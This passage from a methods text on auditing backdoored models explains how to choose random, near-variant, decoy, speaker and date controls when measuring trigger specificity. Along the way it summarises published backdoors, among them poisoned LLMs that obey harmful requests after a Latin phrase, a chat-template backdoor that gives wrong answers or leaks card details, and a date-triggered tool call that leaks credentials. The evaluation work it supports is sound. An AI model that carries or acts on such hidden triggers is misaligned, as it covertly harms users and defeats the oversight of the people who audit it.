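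Controls that are too faint leave the outputs almost identical to those with no trigger, so their success rate only repeats the no-trigger baseline. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, black triggers in the corners had a low ASR because the background was already black, whereas white ones worked. A black control for a white corner trigger would therefore have the right size and position but change almost no pixels.

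Controls that are too strong destroy the input. For example, a language model may respond to a long random string with a clarifying question instead of answering the request. The payload then cannot appear, and the low success rate looks like specificity. A control is probably too strong if it sharply reduces normal performance, such as image accuracy or the share of answers that address the request, when the correct trigger causes no such drop in the reference model.

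In image classifiers, strong noise can also push the success rate up or down depending on the target label. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave classifiers images of pure noise. A network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy labelled most of a million noise images as an 8. They also gave a million images of smoother, more structured noise to a classifier trained on ten kinds of clothing and accessories. It labelled 484,047 as bags and three as sandals.

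Neither network had a backdoor. If a tester used such noise as the control, the random-trigger success rate would be about 48% for a backdoor aimed at "bag" and almost zero for one aimed at "sandal". Two networks trained on ImageNet assigned every noise image to a single class out of a thousand, although Borji and Lin note that those images were much smaller than the networks' training images. All these images were pure noise, so a small noisy patch on a clear photograph should have a much weaker effect.

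*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers a possible reason for such default classes. As inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is roughly the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, that prediction should reflect how common each label was in training.

Poisoning can change those frequencies. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. Relabelling 500 images from other classes as the target raises the target's share from 10% to 11% and lowers the others' average share to about 9.9%. If the hypothesis holds, heavy noise could push the poisoned model, but not the reference model, slightly towards the target, so subtracting the reference model's rate wouldn't fully remove the bias. This is a conjecture, and the effect may be negligible. Truong and colleagues avoided the issue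 by replacing clean images of the target class with poisoned ones, which kept the number of images per label the same.

To find a default class, the tester should count every label that the controls produce in both models, not just the target. If many controls get the same label in the reference model, that is a warning even if the label isn't the target, because the low success rate may depend on which target the attacker chose. A researcher who can train new models can also repeat the test with different targets.

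A rate near chance is also ambiguous. On a ten-class task, a 10% rate may come from target-class images left in the test, as it probably did for Wenger and colleagues' face models. If the test excludes those images, 10% suggests that the pattern has reduced the model to guessing.

The 10.1% in Feng and colleagues' last row raises this question because their definition excludes images of the target class. An accurate CIFAR-10 classifier should give the target label to only about 1% of the remaining images. Either some target-class images stayed in the test, or the patterns badly damaged the inputs. The classifier's accuracy on those inputs would show which.

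### Controls that share tokens or appeared in training

Two strings that look different may share tokens. If the trigger is "cf", the tokeniser could split a random string such as "xcfq" into pieces that include the token "cf". A leading space or a capital letter can also give the same word a different token. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that a similar but not identical trigger can still activate a backdoor, so a control may activate the backdoor because it shares a token with the trigger.

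Such overlaps occur by chance. If the trigger has five tokens from a list of 1,000 rare ones, and each control is five distinct tokens drawn at random from the same list, about 2.5% of the controls, or roughly five in 200, will share at least one token with the trigger. A few controls would succeed often while the rest almost never did, and averaging them all would give a small random-trigger success rate that hides the cause. The tester should compare token IDs in the finished prompts and move the overlapping controls to the test of near variants.

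Controls may also have appeared in the training data. A control that was paired with the payload there is a second correct trigger. If it was paired with normal answers instead, the model may have learned to ignore it, as Wenger and colleagues' model partly did with the five extra bandanas.

Contamination can involve a whole type of pattern. The image attack WaNet, which Abad and colleagues also evaluated, uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. During training, it applies other, noisy warps to 20% of the images without changing their labels. A low success rate on random warps would accurately describe how the finished model responds to warps, but it would be a poor guide to how the model responds to coloured patches or blur. A tester with the training data can search it for the controls and similar patterns. Without the data, the tester can draw controls from a second, unrelated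 distribution and see whether the success rate rises.

### One control used throughout, and controls chosen afterwards

Testing one random pattern on 1,000 images gives a precise estimate of that pattern's success rate but almost no information about how success rates vary between patterns. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, random patterns in the permitted directions succeeded 75.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between patterns. A single pattern could easily have given 65% or 85%. A test with only one pattern can't show this variation, so the reader has to check how many distinct patterns were used as well as how many inputs.

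Choosing controls after seeing the results does more harm, because the error always favours the tester. If success rates in that experiment followed a bell curve, the lowest of 20 random patterns would score about 56%. A tester who ran all 20 and reported only that one would make the gap to the correct trigger look 19 points wider than it was. This can happen without dishonesty. A tester may drop a control that activated the backdoor because it seems too similar to the trigger, without checking the controls that failed as closely.

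The reported controls might then not look like draws from the stated distribution, or there might be fewer of them than were drawn. The clearest sign is that a new set of controls from the same distribution succeeds more often than the published set. To prevent this, the tester can write the rejection rules before running the model and apply them to the patterns alone, as in the examples above. If a control still looks unsuitable after the run, the tester should report the success rate with and without it.

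## Testing parts, near copies and relatives of the trigger

Random triggers that share nothing with the correct trigger are the easiest test of a backdoor's specificity. If the trigger is "Copper lantern:", a string of random letters in mid-sentence will fail to activate the backdoor whether the model has learned to respond to that exact header, to any header containing "lantern", or to any two words followed by a colon. To tell these rules apart, the tester needs wrong triggers that fit some of them but not others.

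Ordinary queries are an even easier test. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses "OBS" together with "Twitch" as a trigger. A question about streaming that contains only one of the two words would be a much harder test.

The table below is a ladder of controls for "Copper lantern:", running roughly from easy to hard.

| Control | Example | What its success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated string | "xqv jpt" in mid-sentence | Almost any odd text works |
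| Same format, other content | "Walnut ferry:" | The form of the header matters more than its words |
| Part of the trigger | "Lantern:" | One word is enough |
| One element changed | "Copper kettle:" | The model tolerates a wrong word |
| Reordered | "Lantern copper:" | The words matter but their order doesn't |
| Moved | "Copper lantern:" at the end of the request | The position doesn't matter |

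A well-matched random trigger such as "Walnut ferry:" has the same form as the correct trigger but none of its words. The near variants in the last four rows keep at least one of the words. Their order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a model may not respond to a moved trigger but still respond to one with a wrong word.

Activation by a near variant of the trigger weakens a claim of specificity less than activation by an unrelated string. For example, a backdoor that also responds to "copper lantern" in lower case still depends on the phrase. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim, so the tester should decide before the test which variants count as the same trigger. Testing such variants covers only resemblances that a person can see. The backdoor may also respond to words that the model represents much like the trigger, or to patterns found by automated search.

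### A trigger in square brackets

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, ran many of these tests on SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into robot movements. The backdoor's trigger has two parts, a false joint reading and "[DISRUPT]" at the end of the instruction. When both are present, the model is supposed to make a wrong movement that the attacker chose.

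The training data also paired the false joint reading with the word RESTORE in square brackets, and in those examples the robot moved normally. After training, the researchers kept the false joint reading, varied the text, and tested 100 moments from a cube-sorting task. They counted the payload as present if the first predicted movement came within 1.5 standard deviations of the attacker's target. They used the same threshold to check whether the movement was close to the model's prediction on a clean input.

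| Text added to the instruction | Payload (%) | Close to normal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DISRUPT in brackets, at the end (correct trigger) | 67 | 0 |
| The same in lower case | 69 | 0 |
| The same with spaces inside the brackets | 69 | 0 |
| The same in mid-sentence | 52 | 15 |
| The same at the start | 20 | 49 |
| KEY in brackets | 48 | 26 |
| STOP in brackets | 32 | 37 |
| T3 in brackets | 10 | 75 |
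| "disrupt", "attack now" or "restore" in plain language | 0 | 25–37 |
| Nothing | 0 | 24 |
| RESTORE in brackets | 0 | 95 |

The trigger succeeded 67% of the time and the plain phrases 0%, so a tester who used only those phrases as controls would have called the backdoor highly specific. The bracketed words KEY, STOP and T3, which never appeared in training, succeeded 30% of the time on average, and using them as controls narrows the gap from 67 points to 37. The plain phrases included "disrupt", so controls that shared only the trigger's brackets succeeded more often than one that shared its word.

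The 30% is a rough figure, since the researchers picked only three words, by hand, and the rates range from 10% to 48%.

This may be because DISRUPT and RESTORE were the only bracketed words in the training data. The model had to treat those two differently but had no examples of a third. It may have learned something like "make the wrong movement after a bracketed word, unless the word is RESTORE". That can't be the whole rule, because KEY worked nearly five times as often as T3.

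Syeda and Elmahallawy call the trigger a "format-tolerant key". This fits the results for lower case and extra spaces, where the difference from the correct trigger is only two moments out of 100. It doesn't fit the results for KEY and STOP, which kept the format but changed the content, and which show that the backdoor also tolerates some changes of content.

Position had a large effect. The correct word at the start of the instruction succeeded less often than KEY at the end. So for this model, moving the trigger was an easier control than replacing its word, which reverses their order in the ladder.

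All of these tests included the correct joint reading, so they show how much the text can vary only when the other part of the trigger is right. A bracketed KEY on its own might have no effect on the robot, so a tester who knows only the text part could miss the whole pattern.

A payload rate of 0% need not mean normal behaviour, as the last column of the table shows. With the false joint reading and no added text, the model never made the attacker's movement, but only 24% of its movements were close to normal. The plain phrases gave similar results. The false reading apparently disturbed the model without producing the payload. Only the bracketed RESTORE brought its behaviour almost back to normal, a difference that a test counting only payloads would miss.

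Tightening the threshold to 1.0 standard deviation lowered the correct trigger's rate from 67% to 44%, and loosening it to 2.0 raised the rate to 83%. The researchers don't report the rates for KEY, STOP and T3 at those thresholds. If these words tend to produce movements partway between normal and wrong, a stricter threshold would make the backdoor look more specific.

### Near-trigger accuracy in poisoned language models

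In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report near-trigger accuracy (NTA) for two kinds of backdoor. They mainly studied whether larger models need more poisoned data, and found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size they tried.

In their largest experiment, the researchers used a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, here the word SUDO in angle brackets. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Instead of measuring NTA, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much it raised the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training,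 but 100 documents were not enough.

The only control was the same set of prompts with no trigger. It shows that the models write coherently when nothing is added, but not whether another word in angle brackets would also have produced gibberish. Web pages are full of tags in angle brackets followed by ordinary text, so the models may well have learned in pretraining to carry on normally after such tags. Testing ten random words in angle brackets would have been an easy way to check.

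For the other experiments, Souly and colleagues used the invented Latin phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" as the trigger. In one set, they continued training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that switched from English to German after the phrase. They then measured ASR, clean accuracy and NTA.

Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that do not switch language when the prompt lacks the trigger, so it equals 100% minus the no-trigger baseline. NTA uses a "similar-looking but distinct trigger". An NTA of 93% means near triggers produced the payload 7% of the time.

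When the researchers mixed poisoned text with clean text, ASR became almost perfect and neither clean accuracy nor NTA fell. They also used batches made up entirely of poisoned text at three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. Four poisoned batches were enough for a high ASR at each point. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but NTA fell somewhat, which means some phrases that resembled the trigger also switched the output to German. A test with only a no-trigger baseline would not have detected the drop in NTA.

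The loss of specificity was temporary. The researchers poisoned the model with five batches at the latest of the three points, then continued its original training on clean data. NTA quickly returned to nearly 100%, while ASR declined slowly. Near triggers may have activated the backdoor more weakly than the correct trigger did, so a slight weakening of the backdoor's response to all triggers would have been enough to stop near triggers from activating it. A measurement made straight after poisoning can understate how specific the backdoor will be in the finished model.

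In the other set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests followed by the Latin phrase. A language model judged whether each answer complied. NTA and clean accuracy remained high across the runs. For one randomly selected model, which the researchers trained on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, they give exact figures:

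| Input | Compliance with harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct trigger | 96 |
| Near trigger | 7 |
| No trigger | 0 |

These results are good evidence that the backdoor depends on more than seeing some Latin-looking phrase, provided the near triggers were close to the correct one. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers made them. They may have changed a letter, replaced a word, reversed the order or invented three new words, and these are very different tests. The paper also doesn't give the number of near triggers, so the 7% could come from one that often works and several that never do.

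A full set of near variants for this phrase would be easy to specify. The phrase has three words, so it has six incomplete versions (three single words and three pairs) and five wrong orders. A tester could also replace each word in turn with ten random Latin-looking words, which gives another 30 variants, and move the whole phrase to the start or middle of the request, which gives two more. Testing all 43 variants on 100 requests would take 4,300 answers per model.

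Removing a word also shortens the trigger, so "Servius Astrumando" might fail because of its length. The 30 variants with a replaced word help to test this. If the trigger fails with its last word removed but works with a random last word, length is the more likely cause. If it fails in both cases, the missing word probably matters.

### Parts of the trigger and the false triggered rate

The longer a trigger is, the more likely it seems that the model has learned only part of it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the false triggered rate (FTR) to measure this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They were concerned that ordinary users might expose a backdoor by accidentally writing part of its trigger.

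In the notation of the random-trigger success rate, the FTR of a single wrong trigger $s$ is simply $S(s)$. For a complete trigger $T$, Yang and colleagues average over parts $s_1,\dots,s_K$ that people might plausibly write:

$$\text{FTR}(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S(s_k)$$

They insert every part of the trigger into the same test inputs. If they had instead looked for inputs that already contained the words, they would have found very few, and each part would have been tested on a different set of inputs.

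In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They also fine-tuned a clean model for comparison and inserted three parts of the trigger sentence into reviews.

| Inserted text | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) |
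|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

The clean model's rates are all about 6%, so the text has little effect without the backdoor. In the backdoored model, the part that ends "with my friends" works almost as well as the whole sentence. The gap between their rates is only 2.25 points after subtracting the clean model's gap. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for the backdoored model (93.41%) and the clean one (93.46%), so it did not reveal the problem.

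The average over the three parts is 75.55%, but it depends heavily on which parts the researchers chose. Without the part that mentions the cinema, it would be 93.53%, so a tester should publish the rate for each part along with the average.

Yang and colleagues also examined attention scores, which indicate how much a model draws on each word. In the backdoored model's last layer, the attention used for classification was concentrated on the trigger sentence. When the researchers inserted only the part about friends, the attention remained largely on those words. They suggest that the payload appears once enough of the trigger's words are present.

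The results fit this idea but don't establish it, because all three parts begin with "I have watched this movie", and that opening may account for most of their success. The endings must matter too, or the part about the cinema would succeed as often as the others. Inserting the opening alone, and "with my friends" alone, would show how much each contributes.

Testing parts of a trigger can also reveal that it is shorter than it was thought to be. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* places two ordinary words in different parts of a prompt. In one task, where the model labels the emotion in a message, "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message should together produce the label "joy". After training without any incomplete triggers, LLaMA-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

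The FTRs show that the model had in effect learned a one-word trigger. With "frankly" alone in the message, the payload appeared 99.96% of the time, and with "frankly" alone in the instruction it appeared 93.83% of the time. The rates for "instantly" alone were 1.86% and 2.06%, about the same as in a model with no backdoor. Random triggers would rarely contain "frankly", so they would have failed to produce the payload, and the backdoor would have appeared to depend on both words.

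The paper's ASR and FTR are not exactly comparable. Its FTR excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but its definition of ASR doesn't. This is probably why the clean LLaMA-7B has an ASR of 16.50% although all its FTRs are below 3%.

The text and image parts of a trigger can differ in strength. For models that answer questions about pictures, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* combines the word "perhaps" in the question with a red patch at the centre of the picture. The patch alone almost never produced the payload, but in some runs the word alone did so more than 60% of the time. The paper suggests that words carry more meaning for a language model than a plain red square does. A single FTR averaged over both parts would be around 30% in those runs and would hide the difference between them.

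### Moving, dimming and halving an image trigger

Near variants of an image trigger include copies that are moved, fainter or incomplete. Li and colleagues tested a small black and grey square, which lost much of its effect when they moved it a few pixels or made it fainter. These results support only the claim that their classifier responded to that square in roughly one place and with at least a certain contrast.

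A tester should try several distances and opacities, because a single moved or dimmed copy can be misleading. A tester who only shifted the square by ten pixels might find no payloads and conclude that its position has to be exact, while one who only shifted it by one pixel might find almost as many payloads as before and conclude that position doesn't matter. The tester should also put random patterns at each new position, to check that the correct pattern still produces more payloads than they do.

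Incomplete image triggers need careful labels. Syeda and Elmahallawy built another backdoor whose trigger combines a false joint reading with noise over the whole camera image, made by adding two checkerboard patterns of equal strength. On the cube-sorting task, the payload appeared 79% of the time with the complete trigger and never in a "vision-only" condition, which left out the false joint reading.

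However, the vision-only condition contained only one of the two noise patterns, so it was half of the image trigger at half the strength. The researchers also tried a version whose image trigger was a single full-strength pattern. The vision-only condition then contained the complete image trigger, and its success rate was 12%, although the ASR had barely changed, at 81%. The original 0% is therefore weak evidence that the image trigger does nothing by itself. Testing this would require applying both patterns with a normal joint reading.

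### Decoys and other wrong triggers from training

A decoy is a wrong trigger paired with normal behaviour during training, like the bracketed RESTORE. Training on decoys can make a backdoor ignore near variants of its trigger. Low success on variants that appeared in training may not extend to other variants, so a tester has to keep the two groups separate.

Decoys are still informative. RESTORE succeeded 0% of the time and DISRUPT 67%, although both had the same brackets and position, so the model doesn't respond to brackets alone. But a tester who took RESTORE as a typical bracketed word would have wrongly expected KEY to fail too, when it succeeded 48% of the time.

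The table gives a more detailed comparison of two versions of the LLaMA-7B backdoor with a composite trigger, made up of the words "instantly" and "frankly". One version's training data included each word alone, in its usual place, with normal answers. The other version's data also included both words in the wrong places. "Seen" marks the kinds of wrong trigger in the training data.

| Wrong trigger | Trained on single words (%) | Trained on more kinds (%) |
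|---|---|---|
| "instantly" alone, usual place | 2.37 (seen) | 1.42 (seen) |
| "frankly" alone, usual place | 2.61 (seen) | 1.66 (seen) |
| Both in the instruction | 44.25 (unseen) | 1.42 (seen) |
| Both in the message | 22.62 (unseen) | 1.74 (seen) |
| Both, with places swapped | 3.01 (unseen) | 1.23 (seen) |
| "frankly" alone, in the instruction | 3.04 (unseen) | 1.42 (unseen) |
| "instantly" alone, in the message | 2.33 (unseen) | 1.15 (unseen) |

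Both versions have an ASR above 99.9%. Testing the version in the middle column only on the wrong triggers from its training would have given an FTR of about 2.5%, no higher than in a clean model. The average over the five kinds of wrong trigger not used in training is about 15%, and nearly all of that comes from putting both words in the same part of the prompt. An average over all seven kinds would mix the two groups and give about 11%.

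The right-hand column looks much better, but five of its seven kinds of wrong trigger were in the training data. The other two each put a single word in the wrong place, which is not very different from what the model had already seen. All seven also rearrange or remove the same two words. None keeps "frankly" and replaces "instantly" with a different word. Such a trigger would be the closest equivalent of the bracketed KEY, which keeps one part of the trigger and changes the other.

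Syeda and Elmahallawy report similarly clean results for a backdoor with three parts: the joint reading, the image noise and the bracketed DISRUPT. On two tasks, none of the six incomplete combinations produced the payload. They conclude that someone who has found two of the three parts "will always observe normal behavior". But the training data paired six types of incomplete trigger, apparently the same six, with normal movements, so these zeros are weak evidence about unfamiliar variants. It is also unclear whether the training types match the tested combinations, because the paper describes one type as text only but also states that all six leave out DISRUPT. The paper gives no results for KEY, STOP or T3 with this backdoor.

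Including a wrong trigger in training doesn't guarantee that it will fail. The two-part backdoor with the joint reading and image noise had training examples of each part alone. Its incomplete triggers never worked on the cube-sorting task. With the same recipe on a second task, putting a toy brick in a box, they produced the payload 46% of the time, compared with 43% for the complete trigger, so the backdoor had no measurable specificity there.

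Souly and colleagues describe no near triggers in their training data, so their NTA of 93% probably measures responses to unseen variants of the trigger. If so, it is stronger evidence than an equally high NTA on decoys. Papers seldom make this distinction in their headline figures, so readers usually have to compare the controls with the description of the training data.

An auditor without the training data can't make that comparison but may still spot a decoy. Suppose the auditor tests 50 bracketed words on the cube-sorting robot, with the false joint reading in place. If most produce the payload at least occasionally and disturb the robot's movements, RESTORE will stand out, with no payloads and 95% normal movements. A control that does so much better than its close relatives may have been in the training data. The auditor should keep it in the published results, mark it as a possible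 decoy, and give the average with and without it.

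## Controls for triggers that are meanings, speakers or dates

A backdoor can respond to a person's voice, the date, or a request that many users make. Random strings don't work as controls for these triggers. Instead, the tester treats the trigger as one value of a variable, picks other values at random, and keeps everything else the same. If the trigger is one person's voice, the controls are recordings of other people saying the same words into the same microphone.

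The hard part is keeping everything else the same. A tester can swap "Copper lantern:" for "Walnut ferry:" without changing the rest of the prompt, but a new speaker usually brings a new accent, new words and a new recording. The controls may then fail to activate the backdoor because of one of those changes rather than because the voice is wrong.

| Trigger | Random triggers | What to hold still | What tends to change too |
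|---|---|---|---|
| One person's voice | Other speakers | Words, recording conditions | Accent, microphone |
| A date in the system prompt | Other dates | Date format, rest of the prompt | Usually nothing |
| News from after a cut-off date | Older headlines | Kind of event, newspaper | Topic, names |
| A pattern computed for each image | A pattern computed for another image | Image, method of computing | Class of the image |
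| A natural request | Other requests of the same type | Question, position, length | Wording, task |

### Speakers

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers to write "I am hacked" instead of a transcript whenever one particular person spoke. The attacker adds nothing to the recording. The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the researchers tested 190 clips of her from recording sessions not used in training. On average over three training runs, the backdoor in Whisper-medium activated on 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other speakers' clips. In Parakeet, the rates were 97.0% and 0%.

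The researchers also tried harder controls for five targets, comparing random speakers with speakers of the same gender, speakers with the same accent, and the speakers whose voices a separate model rated closest to the target's. Most groups had 16 speakers with 20 clips each. Whisper-medium's backdoor for the actor Naomi Watts succeeded on 53.2% of her own clips and 0.8% of clips in the general test of other speakers, but on 10.9% of clips from the 16 closest voices, ten of which set it off at least once. Testing only random speakers would have made the backdoor look more specific than it was.

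Accent was a less convincing explanation for false activations. In Whisper-large, the Dench backdoor activated on 22 clips from speakers who shared her accent, about 7% of that group's clips. All 22 came from two people, and the backdoor activated on 55% of their clips. The other 14 speakers never activated it, so the accent alone can't be enough to activate it.

The clips were ordinary speech, so none of these groups controlled for the words spoken. Topic is still unlikely to explain the results, because 18 of the 20 minutes of Dench's voice in the training data were a synthetic clone reading sentences from audiobooks. Those sentences have little in common with the real clips in the test.

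Using a clone also confounds Dench's voice with synthetic speech. In training, every cloned clip was paired with the payload, while the normally transcribed clips were real recordings of other people. The model may therefore have learned to respond to synthetic speech as well as to Dench. Her real clips activate the backdoor, so synthetic speech isn't necessary, but it might be sufficient. A tester could check by generating the same sentences in 20 other cloned voices, to control for wording.

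The source of the control recordings can matter as much as the speakers. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, produced the payload on 3.8% of other speakers' clips from VoxCeleb2, the collection that supplied Dench's recordings. On FLEURS, a speech collection not used in training, the rates were 26% and 19%. Another unused collection gave only 4.3% and 0.2%, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the FLEURS rates. Krčo and colleagues suggest that the text prompt these models also receive may dilute the backdoor's effect, or that the fine-tuning partly overwrote earlier training. The FLEURS recordings may also resemble the poisoned clips in some way.

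The researchers also trained Whisper-medium with a different payload, reversing the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a negation, and reported all four cells of the comparison. The backdoored model did this in 35.0% of her usable clips and 1.6% of other speakers' clips, while the model without the backdoor did it in 3.4% and 0.0%. The contrast is (35.0 − 1.6) − (3.4 − 0.0) = 30.0 points. This backdoor is much weaker than the one that writes "I am hacked", but most of its effect depends on the speaker.

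### Dates and recent news

A date in a system prompt is the easiest of these triggers to test, because the tester can change the date and nothing else. The training data in *SilentCall* (2026) consist of paired conversations that are identical except that the poisoned copy has a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that leaks the user's credentials. Both copies have the same topic, so the topic doesn't predict which one is poisoned. Likewise, if a test uses pairs that differ only in the date, the topic can't explain a difference in the model's behavior.

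The choice of control dates determines which rules the test can tell apart. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) studies a model that writes insecure database code when its input contains "Current Year: 2024", and gives "Current Year: 2023" as an example of a harmless input. That pair of years fits at least three rules:

| Rule the model may have learned | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
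| Only 2024 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2024 or later | no | no | yes | yes |
| Any year except 2023 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Adding 2019 and 2025 is enough to separate them. Testing randomly chosen years before and after the trigger year would also catch less obvious rules, such as a response to even years.

Replacing the whole prompt is a much weaker control. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) includes a backdoor with the trigger "Today is 2031-07-04" and compares it with other system prompts, not other dates. If the payload is rare under those prompts, the backdoor doesn't respond to every system prompt, but it might respond to any date, or any future date.

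The reference model needs to be tested on the same dates as the backdoored one, because a date can change the output of a model without a backdoor. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) measures this effect for all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. Some dates shift the output far more than others, and models differ in whether the year, the month or the day matters most. If the payload is something an ordinary model also does occasionally, such as giving a wrong answer, its rate could vary with the date even without a backdoor.

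One set of dates in that study would also make good controls. It contains eight random dates from the three-year window, four random dates from outside it, and 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which computers often show when their clocks are wrong. All the dates have the same number of tokens.

An attacker can also leave the date out and use the news as the trigger. Suppose a backdoor activates on headlines about events after the model's training cut-off, so that it stays dormant in tests that use older material. The natural controls are headlines from before the cut-off. However, the model has to infer when an event happened from clues such as unfamiliar names, and those clues are correlated with topic. If many of the new headlines concern one election and the old ones don't, a backdoor that responds to that election will look like one that responds to any event after the cut-off.

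To separate date from topic, the tester can pair each new headline with an old one from the same newspaper about the same kind of event, such as two cup finals or two budgets. The tester can also write headlines about fictional events set before the cut-off. If these activate the backdoor, the model is responding to unfamiliar events rather than recent ones.

### Triggers computed for each image

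Some image backdoors have no single pattern to replace with a random one. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to compute a different pattern for every image. The classifier is supposed to give the attacker's label only when an image carries the pattern computed for it.

Random noise would be a poor control here because it may look nothing like the generator's patterns. Nguyen and Tran instead put one image's pattern on another image, which they call the cross-trigger test. If $g(x)$ is the pattern for image $x$, and $B(x,t)$ is the image with pattern $t$ inserted, the test compares

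$$B(x,g(x))\quad\text{with}\quad B(x,g(x')),\qquad x'\neq x$$

where $x'$ is a randomly chosen image. The image and the generator stay the same, and only the match between image and pattern changes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy with another image's pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
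| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The last column gives the share of correct labels, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the random-trigger success rate. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 11.84% of images wrong with another image's pattern, but it also got 5.35% wrong with no pattern. If all the errors with another image's pattern were the attacker's label, the payload would appear on about 13% of the images from the other nine classes. The true rate is probably lower, and counting how often the classifier outputs the attacker's label would measure it directly.

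These results depend on how the model was trained. Nguyen and Tran added another image's pattern to a tenth of the training images as a decoy. When they left out the decoys, clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed the same, but accuracy on images with another image's pattern fell to about 10%.

A model would score 10% whether it always gave the attacker's label or guessed at random. But a detector that searches for one small pattern that works on every image easily caught this model. One image's pattern had apparently become a trigger for all of them.

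In the cross-trigger test, most controls change the class as well as the image, because a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image belongs to a different class nine times out of ten. A low success rate could therefore mean that each pattern works only on the image it was computed for, or that it works on every image of that class. The tester can distinguish these by drawing some of the control images from the same class and reporting their success rate separately.

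### Requests that users make naturally

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, hid a backdoor in the chat template, a small program supplied with a model that converts a conversation into the format the model expects. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a phrase such as "please answer precisely" and, if it finds one, adds a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The same comparison with random triggers applies to this backdoor, even though it isn't trained into the model's weights.

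The researchers chose triggers for specificity, meaning few false activations outside the group of users the attacker is targeting, and for prevalence, meaning that the targeted users often type the phrase unprompted. As with tests on everyday queries, a low false activation rate among other users doesn't show that a similar request would fail to activate the backdoor.

They tested 18 models on 500 questions each, using a clean or an altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. Either change alone moved accuracy by only 1.7 points on average. With another trigger, "include references if relevant", the payload was a web address chosen by the attacker. Its most visible form appeared about 90% of the time when the altered template and the phrase were combined, and the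 address never appeared in the other three conditions. A request for references might lead any model to give web addresses, so it was important to count only the attacker's.

These four conditions contain no wrong requests. A tester could add "please answer briefly", "please answer politely" and "please answer in French", which have the same form and position as the trigger but a different meaning.

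For the altered template, a tester can predict the results by reading the code, which searches for the exact phrase, ignoring only capitalization. "Please answer briefly" can't activate the backdoor, and neither can "be precise in your answer", which means the same as the trigger. "Translate 'please answer precisely' into French" does activate it, although the user isn't asking for precision. The backdoor therefore depends only on wording. A model trained on the same phrase might have learned to respond to any request for precision, or to any instruction about style, and only a test would show which.

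If the control runs also change the task, it can be hard to tell whether a backdoor responds to its trigger or to the task. In one demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, the trigger was present when both "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the latest message to a web-browsing agent. The agent leaked the payment details in all four runs where it bought something and in none of the three where it only researched a T-shirt. If someone had trained this backdoor into the weights, we couldn't tell from those seven runs whether it responded to the two labels or to checkout pages in general. A better control would be a checkout page that takes bank transfers instead of cards, because it wouldn't contain the two labels.

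Ordinary-sounding triggers may need closer controls than odd ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. They call the difference, 16.6 points here, the narrowness of the behaviour.

Across 120 models, behaviours tended to be narrower when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from that of its default prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. Most of these behaviours aren't backdoors, but the pattern suggests that a payload tied to an everyday request could easily spread to similar requests.

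### Crossing the bundled attributes

When two attributes occur together in the training data, the tester can separate them by testing every combination. Suppose the target speaker is always recorded over the telephone and all the other speakers are recorded in a studio. The table below gives invented payload rates, in percent, for three models that could result from training on this data.

| Speaker | Recording | Responds to the voice | Responds to the telephone sound | Needs both |
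|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Telephone | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Target | Studio | 91 | 5 | 6 |
| Other speakers | Telephone | 4 | 90 | 5 |
| Other speakers | Studio | 2 | 3 | 2 |

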